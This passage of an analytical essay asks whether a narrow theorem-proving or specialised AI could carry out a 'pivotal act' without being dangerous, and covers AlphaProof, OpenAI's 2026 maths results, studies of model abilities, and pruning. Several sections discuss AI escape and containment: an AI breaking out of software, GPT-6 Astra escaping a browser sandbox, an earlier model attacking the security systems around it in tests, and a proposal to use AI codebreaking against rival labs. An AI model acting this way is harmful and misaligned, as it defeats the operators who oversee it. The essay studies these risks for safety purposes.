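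Yudkowsky estimates that the leading developers would have at most two years. To finish a ten-year project in that time with a simulator 100 times faster, simulation would have to make up about 81 per cent of the work, rising to about 98 per cent for a 60-year project. Moriarty's ten months with a microscope suggest that the real share is much lower, at least for diamond.

The calculation assumes the amount of laboratory work stays the same. If simulation is 40 per cent of the project and better designs also halve everything else, the project runs about 3.3 times as fast, instead of 1.7 times. A fast simulator could also increase the laboratory work if it produces thousands of plausible designs that people have to make and test before they can reject them.

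## Would an AI that only proves theorems be enough?

An AI that works on formal proofs would avoid the laboratory delays that hold back nanotechnology, because it could try millions of arguments and have a computer check each one. Mathematics is also where Yudkowsky concedes most to people who hope for a safe, specialized AI.

### What Yudkowsky concedes

In his 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, Ngo asked whether an AI could make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky said his model of intelligence didn't rule it out. He imagined aliens who would trade an aligned superintelligence for a machine-readable proof of one theorem slightly beyond human reach. His example was the ABC conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of two numbers and of their sum.

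A plausible way to save the world would then be to build what he called a shallow mind. It would memorise an enormous number of fairly simple proof patterns by practising on its own, and it would search very deeply through combinations of them. It would never understand mathematics as abstractly as people do. He wasn't sure this would work.

Human mathematicians pursue goals, proving small theorems on the way to large ones. Yudkowsky therefore thought the AI would need an outer program, like AlphaZero's search, to direct it. But this outer program might be powerful enough without being able to reflect on itself, so a superhuman theorem prover need not be an agent.

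He said that if a pivotal act could consist only of proofs that nobody had to explain to people, this line of research would "immediately trump everything else", but that he still wouldn't know how to build such an AI without killing everybody. He thought an AI with the general intelligence of a dull person, trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level.

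Commenting on a later document by Ngo, Yudkowsky wrote that he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann Hypothesis before the world ends, but not so fine with one designing nanomachinery that protein-built factories could make. He thought it was no coincidence that only the second has a path to a pivotal act.

The concession therefore leaves the inseparability claim intact. To use it against him, a critic would have to find a pivotal act that requires only proving theorems.

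### Why a computer can judge a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. For example, a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even can start by defining an even number as twice a whole number. If a = 2i and b = 2j, then a + b = 2(i + j), which is also twice a whole number. To check the proof, the computer only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule.

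Neither the prover nor the checker needs a model of the physical world, whereas even analysing someone else's collider data requires one. There is also no human judge to persuade, so a false proof fails the check however eloquent it is. An AI could still gain from finding a bug in the checker, so the checker should be simple. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro point to a checker that takes only 300 lines of code.

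Finding a proof is much harder than checking it. If a proof takes 40 steps and every step offers two choices, there are 2⁴⁰ possible sequences, or about 1.1 trillion. Given a statement that lies halfway, the prover can instead search for two proofs of 20 steps each, which involves only about 2.1 million sequences in total. Choosing good halfway statements saves so much work that some form of goal-setting is very useful even in pure mathematics.

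### Buying a ban with theorems

*Pivotal acts from Math AIs* attempts to meet Yudkowsky's challenge. It assumes an AI that produces machine-readable proofs and is also very good at formally defined problems in computer science. Its owners would use it to make at least $100 billion in finance, nuclear energy, materials science or any other field where a new theorem might be profitable. They would spend the money on an international intelligence agency that looks for dangerous AI research, and then persuade governments to enforce a ban.

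The post puts the annual budgets of the NSA and CIA at $10 billion and $15 billion, so $100 billion would pay for both for four years. The AI would help the agency by attacking common forms of encryption and finding unknown security flaws in software. The author admits having thought much less about the last stage, in which the agency gains enough moral authority to stop the research.

One commenter objected that these were two plans, one for getting rich and one for saving the world with money, and that it would be easier to ask a billionaire or a government for the money. The author agreed, and added that a rich backer could start without waiting for the AI. But if money is all the AI contributes, people could already do the rest without it, so the plan is not a weak pivotal act. Another commenter expected somebody to steal such a valuable machine. The author replied that the owners would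 keep it offline in a shielded room, where probably only a state could get at it.

Codebreaking is a better candidate, because the AI might do something that people can't. Some widely used encryption would fail if anybody could quickly split a very large number into its two prime factors. An AI could prove that 3,233 is the product of two smaller whole numbers by naming 53 and 61. The same kind of proof for a number with several hundred digits might decrypt a rival laboratory's messages, and the AI would not have to know that messages or rivals exist. But nobody knows whether a fast enough method exists, and reading the messages wouldn't stop the laboratory's research.

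Finding security flaws would do more to stop rivals, but the AI would need a precise description of real software. An AI that is superhuman at breaking into computers from such descriptions has one of the skills it would need to escape. This version of the plan would therefore be more effective against rivals, but it would lose some of the safety that made mathematics attractive.

### Provably safe systems

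Tegmark and Omohundro would use proofs for defence. In their scheme, each program carries a proof that it obeys certain rules, and special hardware runs the program only if the proof passes a check. If every powerful chip worked this way, nobody could run an AI that lacked a proof of safety. Machines that make DNA would likewise fill only orders that came with a proof of harmlessness. An AI could write the programs and the proofs, but people would keep control of the checker.

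Protecting the world's computers with proven software would be a pivotal outcome, and the prover's part in it could be quite narrow. The work has four steps: discovering a useful algorithm, specifying what the program must do, writing the program, and proving that it meets the specification. People have done all four for seL4, a small operating-system core, with what Tegmark and Omohundro call "gargantuan effort". An AI would mainly make such work fast enough to do on a global scale.

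Tegmark and Omohundro think the last two steps are the hard ones. Neural networks already discover many valuable algorithms, but a trained network is too messy to verify easily, so the program has to express the same knowledge in ordinary code. They suggest getting that code by having an AI explain its own knowledge or having another AI extract it from the network. They concede that the first method may require AGI, in which case the method could come too late.

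Tegmark and Omohundro's confidence in proofs depends on how well a formal model matches a real machine. They argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a superintelligence may find it. But a proof rules out only the violations that its model can represent. A proof about a program would not prevent the Rowhammer attack if it assumed that neighbouring rows of memory never affect each other. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a chip with a hidden capacitor that a rare instruction gradually charges until it opens a back door. They list better hardware models and reliable tamper detection among the unsolved problems.

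Even with perfect proofs, somebody would have to make every chip manufacturer adopt the standard and deal with the chips people already own. Proofs could make a worldwide agreement easier to enforce, but countries would still have to sign it.

### A safe assistant with nothing decisive to do

In a web forum debate about a narrow mathematics assistant, participants agreed more about its limits than about its safety. One participant argued that an AI trained only on mathematics wouldn't know that the physical world exists, since nobody can deduce that from the axioms of arithmetic. It could become somewhat better than any human at proofs without knowing that it had operators.

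A critic replied that people can't secure computers even against other people. An AI might break out of its software without knowing anything about human life, and infect a developer's machine when the developer logged in to fix a fault. The critic also asked how anyone would get world-saving work out of a proof assistant. If people had to understand its proofs, they would need to communicate with it much more than yes and no answers allow.

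The defender accepted that the assistant would not save the world, and claimed only that it could be much better at mathematics than a general AI could safely be. They proposed that if the AI also needed to know programming, variable names and other clues about people could be removed from its training code. This seems right for systems slightly above human level, though the critic's worry becomes more serious as the AI gets better at reasoning about programs.

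### Who writes the statement?

All these proposals need somebody to turn a practical problem into a formal statement. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is fairly easy to write a specification that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, but not easy to write one for "don't drive humanity extinct". They want people to write these specifications with help from AI.

A theorem stating that a machine melts GPUs and harms nothing else would have to define a GPU, a living thing and harm, and describe every environment the machine might enter. If the definition of a living thing left out lichen, the machine could harm lichen even if the proof were correct. The AI could help write the definitions only if it knew a great deal about the world, and people would then have to judge its work, so the two advantages of mathematics would disappear.

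Proofs could still help with a pivotal act. People might write the statement themselves and ask the AI only for the proof, as in the simulator plan, where the AI had to prove limits on the simulator's errors. But it is hard to find a statement that people can write correctly but can't prove, and whose proof would be enough to stop the rivals, and nobody in these discussions has produced one.

### AlphaProof and its successors

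AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, comes close to the shallow mind that Yudkowsky described. It treats a proof in Lean as a one-player game. A position is the available facts and the statements still to prove, and a move is a step such as rewriting an equation or splitting a problem into cases. A neural network suggests moves and estimates how much work remains, while a search modelled on AlphaZero's explores promising sequences of moves. If a move splits the problem into parts, AlphaProof has to prove them all. Lean checks whether each attempt has succeeded, so AlphaProof can learn from its own practice.

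To train its theorem prover, DeepMind needed far more problems in Lean than people had written, so it used a language model to turn about a million problems written in ordinary language into roughly 80 million formal ones. Some translations were wrong, but this did little harm because the prover could still practice by trying to prove or disprove them. If people relied on a proof to carry out a pivotal act, the same kind of mistake could leave them with a valid proof of the wrong statement.

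At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a separate geometry program solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the programs took up to three days on some of them. For the hardest, AlphaProof first trained on variants it had generated.

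In 2025, Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, solved five of that year's six problems in Lean. It is less specialised because it also uses a language model to sketch arguments in ordinary mathematical prose. In January 2026, a user combined it with GPT-5.2, a general model, to settle a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Aristotle supplied the Lean proof.

### General models catch up

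International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad. Alexander Wei of OpenAI reported that its experimental model scored 35 points at the 2025 contest. DeepMind's entry was a version of Gemini, its general model, which worked in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. A comment in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* says that OpenAI's model used no formal system and, unlike provers that follow AlphaZero, apparently learned through general training methods.

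General models then moved on to research. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, the best score in July 2025 was about 5 per cent. In September 2026, QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported that OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra had scored about 98 per cent on a corrected version. Most of these problems require an answer that a computer can check against the correct one, so the score measures something different from the ability to write proofs.

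In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented work on ten long-standing problems. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean versions of all ten proofs were complete. According to OpenAI's statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, finding the solutions took about $2,000 worth of computation, and the same model turned its arguments into Lean. A general model was now both finding proofs and formalizing them, which had been a job for specialist systems.

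A month later, OpenAI used a newer, unreleased model on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that it can. According to the company's account in Willison (2026), *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, about 10,000 copies of the model worked on this and other problems for 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours putting the proof into Lean. Two mathematicians who had been working on related questions have disputed how OpenAI reached its result, and OpenAI denies using their work.

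Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) says that the Lean check gives mathematicians confidence in the proof. They still have to compare the formal statement with the original problem. The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?* explains that in OpenAI's example, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force sets it moving. The official problem allows this force, but the Lean check does not show that a fluid can break down without one.

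### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results, after giving its unreleased model about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts include a claim that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros where the real part of its input exceeds 7/8. The Riemann Hypothesis, which was Yudkowsky's example, would lower that limit to 1/2. The claim is therefore a large step towards the hypothesis but not a proof of it.

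OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland says people should treat this claim as unverified until they can use the model themselves. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) includes parts of the prompt, which told the model to produce a full solution even if the problem was "open".

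Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The company says its own audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Infobae also reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the unchecked proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. OpenAI's mathematical advisory group has not endorsed the findings, although Engadget describes them as confirmed.

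Some of the papers are almost unreadable. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recalls a senior colleague saying that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown one straight into the bin. That is a serious fault in a paper, but it wouldn't matter to Yudkowsky's aliens, who wanted only a machine-readable proof.

Lean also can't check whether a result is new. In 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found existing solutions that the keeper of the list had missed. People who know the literature therefore have to check whether the 2026 results are new, even where the proofs are certainly correct.

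### Is the model behind them general?

OpenAI has not named or released the model, so nobody outside the company can test what else it does. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) identifies it as the one behind the Navier–Stokes proof. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Claims Solution To “Millennium Prize Math Problem” In Just 88 Hours* (2026) quotes OpenAI describing that model as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". N+'s *¿En Qué Consiste el Problema del Milenio 'Navier Stokes'?* reports that it did unusually well on a range of tests, including mathematics. Its agents ran code and sent each other 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes.

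All this suggests a general model, probably with a lot of extra training in mathematics. If so, its success doesn't show that Yudkowsky's shallow mind would work. AlphaProof is much better evidence for that, but it has shown its ability mainly on contest problems, and even its network was first trained on text about mathematics and code. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a prover that learned only mathematics and can settle hundreds of research problems.

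Yudkowsky told Ngo that much of his concern was about which kind of AI comes first, whatever might be possible in principle. He thought a harmless specialist AI had the best chance in research mathematics, but a general model seems to have come first there.

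## Do uneven language models separate useful from dangerous abilities?

A language model can solve a research problem in mathematics yet fail a puzzle that most people find easy. Researchers often call this uneven capability profile "jagged", and it gives another reason to hope for a weak pivotal act. A general model might be superhuman at the useful work but very bad at whatever it would need to overpower its operators, even if nobody set out to build a specialist. How likely this is depends on how closely language models' abilities improve together and which abilities lag behind.

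### Full marks in mathematics, none in memory

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures the unevenness with tests adapted from those psychologists give to people. It divides intelligence into ten abilities worth 10 points each, and a score of 100 means an AI matches a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
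| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

The zero for storing memories means GPT-5 could not learn anything lasting from its own experience. That would hinder an AI with a long plan, as it did Ngo's imagined experimenter that forgets what it was doing. But the row most relevant to danger is reasoning about new problems, which includes planning and working out what other people believe. GPT-4 scored zero out of ten there, and GPT-5 scored seven. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition leaves out autonomous agency, so even a perfect score would not show whether a model could carry out a plan unprompted.

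METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, measures a model's ability by its "50% time horizon", the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated this for nine sets of tests. The best models of the time had horizons of between 50 and more than 200 minutes in mathematics contests, science questions and coding. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when they had to operate a computer through its screen or a web browser. Tesla's self-driving software was doubling its performance about every 20 months, compared with every two to six months for language models in mathematics and coding.

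These estimates are rough, since METR had to guess many of the human times. Some of the failures were also less significant than they look. In one test of computer use, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75 per cent of the failures its designers examined, so the models may have chosen the right action but missed the button.

Computer use was improving about as fast as the stronger abilities, and METR put it roughly two years behind them. If a horizon doubles every four months, it grows fiftyfold in about 23 months. A gap like this gives operators a delay, which they would be unwise to treat as a permanent limit. But abilities have remained uneven overall, and in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still expects horizons across economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

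More recent tests also found surprising failures. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, adapted versions of tests that psychologists use on patients. In one test, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and tries not to reopen boxes that are certain to be empty. Eleven people, relying on memory, averaged 0.88 out of 1 on the hard version with pictures. Several models scored close to zero, although they were given a full record of their earlier moves.

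Adding a written description to the picture sometimes helped enormously, even though the text contained no new information. In one case it raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99. When the tests used only text, the best models did as well as people or better. So the weakness was mostly in handling pictures, and a model that fails a picture-based test could still be very capable at reading and writing.

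### One component for most of the scores

A model can be much better at some tasks than others even if abilities are strongly correlated across models. Every pupil in a class may do worse in French than in mathematics, while the pupils who are best at one are also best at the other. Similarly, language models might all be poor at vision, and the model that is best at mathematics might still be the best at vision.

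Researchers usually look for such patterns with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much as possible of the variation between models. It then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much as possible of what is left, and so on. If there are K tests and every pair has the same positive correlation ρ, the first component's share of the variation is

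(1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K.

Five unrelated tests would give 20 per cent, and five tests with a correlation of 0.7 would give 76 per cent.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed the test scores of 77 models from 21 families. The first principal component, roughly an average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation in scores, and the first three together accounted for about 97 per cent. Some of the models were trained mainly on code, but this specialisation showed up mostly in the small third component, which reflected programming ability.

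Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a more varied set of tests, including video games and office work, and the first component's share fell to about half. A second component was only just distinguishable from chance. Models scored higher on it if they were good at acting as agents but worse at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, so the component probably reflects that choice.

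The studies from 2026 also found a strong common factor. Haznitrama and colleagues found one in published scores for 156 models. *AGC-Bench* (2026) found that models that did well at one kind of creative task tended to do well at the others, which matters here because Yudkowsky suspects that nanoengineering takes imagination. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one component explained almost 70 per cent of the variation in its data, and that up to three components were larger than chance would produce. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) examined how the pattern changed over time.

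| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the largest component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% |
| Epoch AI | not stated | up to 39 | about 50% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 creative domains | 81.5% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, after removing the trend over time | 19 | 5 | 77% |

Most of these shares are higher than the 40 to 60 per cent typical of human intelligence tests. Older studies agreed less. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes one in which a single factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variation, and an earlier study of 29 models that found three factors.

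Part of the agreement between tests comes from progress over time. Newer models are generally better at everything than older ones, so two abilities can look closely linked even if developers improved them separately. To allow for this, Krakauer compared each model's score with the score expected from its release date. The first component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent, which is still high. In his newest group it was only 64 per cent, but that group contained four models and used a slightly different set of tests.

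Krakauer also removed the first component and found that the remaining scores had an average correlation of −0.24. He took this as a sign that models were specialising beneath their general ability, but the average is poor evidence for that. Removing the component forces the remaining scores to roughly cancel out, so with five equally weighted tests their average correlation would be about −0.25 even if they were pure noise. The correlations between individual pairs of tests are more informative. Models that did better than expected on graduate-level science also tended to do better than expected on competition mathematics, and noticeably worse on school arithmetic.

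A study's answer also depends on which tests it includes. The picture puzzles that Haznitrama and colleagues used had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average score on standard tests, though with so few models this could easily be chance. If an ability is unusual enough, the common factor may not predict it well.

### A system at +3

Suppose researchers could measure T, a system's ability at a pivotal task, and D, its ability to defeat its operators, across many systems, and scaled both to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that T and D follow bell curves with a correlation of r. We can then ask how likely an exceptionally useful system, with a T of +3, is to have a D below +1.

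Among systems with that T, D averages 3r and has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). The probability is therefore

Φ((1 − 3r) / √(1 − r²)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With r at 0.7, for example, the average D is 2.1 and the standard deviation is 0.71. The system would have to be 1.1 below the average, or about 1.54 standard deviations, and this happens about 6 per cent of the time.

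| Correlation r | Average D when T is +3 | Chance that D is below +1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 54% |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 6% |
| 0.95 | 2.85 | less than one in a hundred million |

The conclusion depends heavily on how strongly the two abilities are correlated. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests. It was 0.79 for tests of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for tests of different kinds. If T and D had a correlation of 0.73, the chance in the example would be about 4 per cent.

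A laboratory would still need only one suitable system for a weak pivotal act. With r at 0.7, about six in every hundred systems at +3 would have a D below +1. The laboratory would have to identify them, and a system with a high D might be good at hiding it. If better precautions let the operators safely contain any system with a D below +2, the share of suitable systems at +3 would rise from 6 to 44 per cent.

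The calculation is only an illustration. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that scales of AI ability have no true unit, because a small increase in score may reflect a huge increase in ability, or the reverse. A score of +3 means only that a system is far ahead of those it was compared with. The bell curve is also an assumption, and it is least trustworthy for extreme cases such as this one. Nobody has measured the correlation that matters here, between ability at a pivotal task and ability to overpower people. The studies above rely mainly on tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and similar skills.

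### What developers chose to build

Even a perfectly measured correlation would describe only the systems people have made. Like the correlations among human abilities, it would not show which abilities a system could do without. The models in these studies are also similar, because their developers trained them on overlapping internet text and then tried to improve them on many of the same tests. The samples leave out specialized systems such as AlphaFold and AlphaZero, which would have been extreme exceptions.

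Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same test results. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, so improving a model at one task improves it at all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each one because customers want models that can do everything. Yudkowsky's argument depends on something like the deep world, at least for the abilities involved in a pivotal act. In the contingent world, a developer could skip the work on the dangerous abilities.

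Epoch AI takes Claude's relative weakness in advanced mathematics as slight evidence for the contingent world, and the heavy spending on specialised training data as somewhat stronger evidence. It suggests testing a model on an unusual task it was never trained on, to see whether its score matches its general level. This is difficult because nobody outside the companies knows what the models were trained on.

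Some abilities may be linked while others are separate. Writing software and breaking into it might depend on one ability, while vision and persuasion depend on others. A designer who wants a passively safe model therefore needs to know whether particular useful and dangerous abilities are linked, which an average over many pairs won't show.

### The dangerous skill came with the useful ones

Hacking is the dangerous ability with the clearest recent evidence, and GPT-6 Astra has it along with scientific skill. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model, which did so well on FrontierMath, is also the first the company has placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety rules.

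A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. In OpenAI's tests, Astra broke out of the protective "sandbox" of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the computer itself. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control. While working on a set of 20 recently disclosed flaws, it found and used two others that nobody had reported.

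These are OpenAI's own assessments, and they describe Astra with fewer restrictions than the public version has. But they are striking because Yudkowsky's list of dangerous abilities includes getting onto the internet without permission and breaking into other machines. The first warning came less than a week after OpenAI announced Astra's ten mathematical results, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026). That warning, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), reported large advances in coding and cybersecurity together.

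One reason programming and hacking skills go together is that someone who understands a program well enough to repair it can often see how to break it. Programming also seems to help models act as agents. Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted GPT-4's scores on tests of carrying out tasks on its own, using only results from models weaker than GPT-3.5. Programming ability contributed most to the prediction.

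The link between hacking and mathematics is less certain, because a company that wants one model to do everything may train it hard on both. Astra shows that a single system can have both skills, but testing whether mathematical skill brings hacking skill would require a model trained on mathematics alone.

Astra's good behaviour in tests does not make it passively safe. OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking tasks and left them a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without the usual safeguards, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. If the result carries over to real use, Astra is less inclined to misbehave than its predecessor but more able to do harm if it does misbehave. AI agents gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems in 2026, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical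 capabilities* (2026) cites one such incident and Astra's cyber skills as signs of growing risk.

The known weaknesses of language models offer little protection against this kind of danger. An AI that can type commands doesn't need good vision to break into a server. Poor vision would be a bigger obstacle to building molecular machines, which requires interpreting microscope images and handling materials. A weak pivotal act that depends on laboratory work would therefore need nearly the opposite of today's pattern of strengths and weaknesses. The lack of lasting memory is a more promising limit because it would hamper a long escape plan, but it would also hamper a long research project.

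### "AGI Ruin" four years later

In 2026, a reviewer compared the 43 points of *AGI Ruin* with the models that companies had built since. The reviewer still agreed with most of the essay, but thought experience had refuted, in the respect that matters, point 8, which says that an AI able to drive red cars will also be able to drive blue ones. Companies spend billions of dollars on practice environments for particular kinds of work. A model that practises one kind improves at it much faster than at everything else, and only some of the skill carries over.

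If so, developers can choose what a model becomes good at. The reviewer suggested short, checkable tasks that would help keep later AI systems safe, such as catching a model that cheats on tests or checking whether it described its actions truthfully. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who answered Yudkowsky's essay in 2022, got credit for expecting AI to learn from many short tasks.

The reviewer also said that people can follow the work of an AI that is better than they are. Models in the spring of 2026 were already much better than the reviewer at finding security flaws, but mainly because they were fast and never got tired. The reviewer could have understood almost everything they did if it had been explained. This supports the earlier idea that an AI might achieve a great deal by doing a vast amount of ordinary work. The example is awkward, though, because finding security flaws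 is also how an AI would escape.

One critic replied that software engineering is the kind of task people should want an AI to be bad at. The critic argued that companies train models on work that is profitable and easy to check, so the models have become good at programming and AI research but remain poor at the conceptual work that safety needs. The reviewer answered that the critic was describing companies' incentives, while Yudkowsky had made a claim about what training can do. The reviewer added that models were learning plenty of things, but not to take over the world or to manipulate people into doing anything at all.

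The critic also thought the reviewer had misread point 8, which concerns only AIs that can do enough useful work to matter. The critic argued that special training can push such an AI only slightly ahead of its general level, and that models that become good at software engineering also become good at legal work.

The reviewer asked why companies would pay for practice in law and programming if skills carried over that well, since mathematics problems are much cheaper to produce. The critic answered that a model that practised only mathematics would soon stop improving even at mathematics, because it would adapt too closely to those problems. Another participant mostly sided with the reviewer. This person had thought that training on reasoning problems might carry over widely, and was struck by how little it did. The participant expected more mathematics practice to be the best way to improve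 a current model's mathematics, and the critic agreed.

By the end, their positions were closer than they had seemed. The critic proposed that models of the same generation differ according to what each was trained to do, while a new generation is better at nearly everything. This fits the statistics fairly well, since the common factor is large and developers' choices show up in smaller components, but Krakauer still found a strong common factor after removing the trend over time, which doesn't quite fit.

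Settling the disagreement over how much special training can achieve would require figures such as the share of the benefit of programming practice that goes to other skills. The reviewer guessed that companies know this share, but nobody in the discussion could supply it. If the critic is right that special training adds only a little, a language model good enough for a pivotal act would need a very high general level and would probably be dangerous. Developers have more control over which abilities a model gains if most of the benefit stays with the skill being trained. But every model under discussion had first been trained on a broad mass of human writing, so it had learned a great deal about people before any special training began.

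## Can a narrow system be trained alone or cut out of a general one?

A developer who wants a specialist can train a network on one subject from the start, or train a general network and remove everything else. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tried both with small networks. They found that some skills are very hard to learn without practice on a wider range of tasks, and that a trained network often mixes its skills so thoroughly that nobody can cut one out cleanly.

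### When narrow practice fails

The first experiment trains a network to classify whether 16 particular digits in a string of 64 zeros and ones include an odd or even number of ones. The network isn't given the positions of those 16 digits, and there are about 490 trillion possible sets. Even a network that uses 15 of the correct positions and ignores the last does no better than chance.

The 16 positions form four groups of four, and each group can be its own puzzle. A few extra digits at the start of the string show which puzzle to solve. The small puzzles are much easier, since there are only 635,376 ways to choose four positions from 64. A network that can solve all four can solve the large one by combining its answers, because the total is odd when one or three of the groups contain an odd number of ones.

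Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the large puzzle alone, and none had learned it after two billion examples. They then trained 40 on an equal mixture of all five puzzles, and 27 learned the large one, typically within 200 million examples.

If inventing a nanofactory is like the large puzzle, an AI that practises only nanofactory design may never learn it. But the smaller puzzles were all about the same string of digits, so by analogy a chemist AI might need broad practice in physics and mathematics but none with people. The problem would be more serious if reasoning about people were one of the prerequisite skills, as it was in Yudkowsky's account of how humans became intelligent.

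Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and don't know how common the effect is in real tasks. They point out that self-driving cars don't have to learn from a broad collection of text. AlphaZero and AlphaFold 2 also did very well with data from a single domain.

### Cutting a network down

In the second experiment, the researchers trained networks on two families of these puzzles, then tried to delete the networks' skill at one family while keeping their skill at the other. They measured how much each neuron mattered to the family they wanted to keep, then pruned the network by deleting the least important neurons first. Even when they had pruned as much as they could without losing the wanted skill, a little more training often brought back some of the unwanted one. The result depended heavily on the random numbers each network started from, and in some networks the two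 skills could be separated cleanly.

They got a better result by training the network further on the wanted puzzle before pruning it, while making this quantity as small as possible:

L + λ Σ_g √(Σ θ_i²)

Here L is the network's error on the wanted puzzle, the θ_i are the weights attached to neuron g, and λ sets how strongly the formula penalizes large weights. A neuron that does nothing for the wanted puzzle adds to the second term without reducing the first, so training shrinks all its weights towards zero. After this training, the researchers couldn't recover the network's ability to solve the unwanted puzzle, however much they pruned.

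They also compared pruning with distillation, in which a small network learns to copy the outputs of a large one. They started with a network that could read all ten handwritten digits and wanted a small one that read only the even digits with 97 per cent accuracy. Pruning needed fewer examples than distillation or training from scratch. It could also produce smaller networks, since the other methods didn't reliably reach 97 per cent with fewer than 25 neurons.

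Pruning also seemed to work better when they turned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, into a specialist in the programming language Python. But after they retrained the pruned model, it made little difference whether they had removed the least relevant parts or random ones. The model didn't seem to have a separate set of Python neurons that they could keep. They also didn't test what else the pruned model could do, so although it was smaller than the original, it may not have been much narrower.

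### Leaving a subject out

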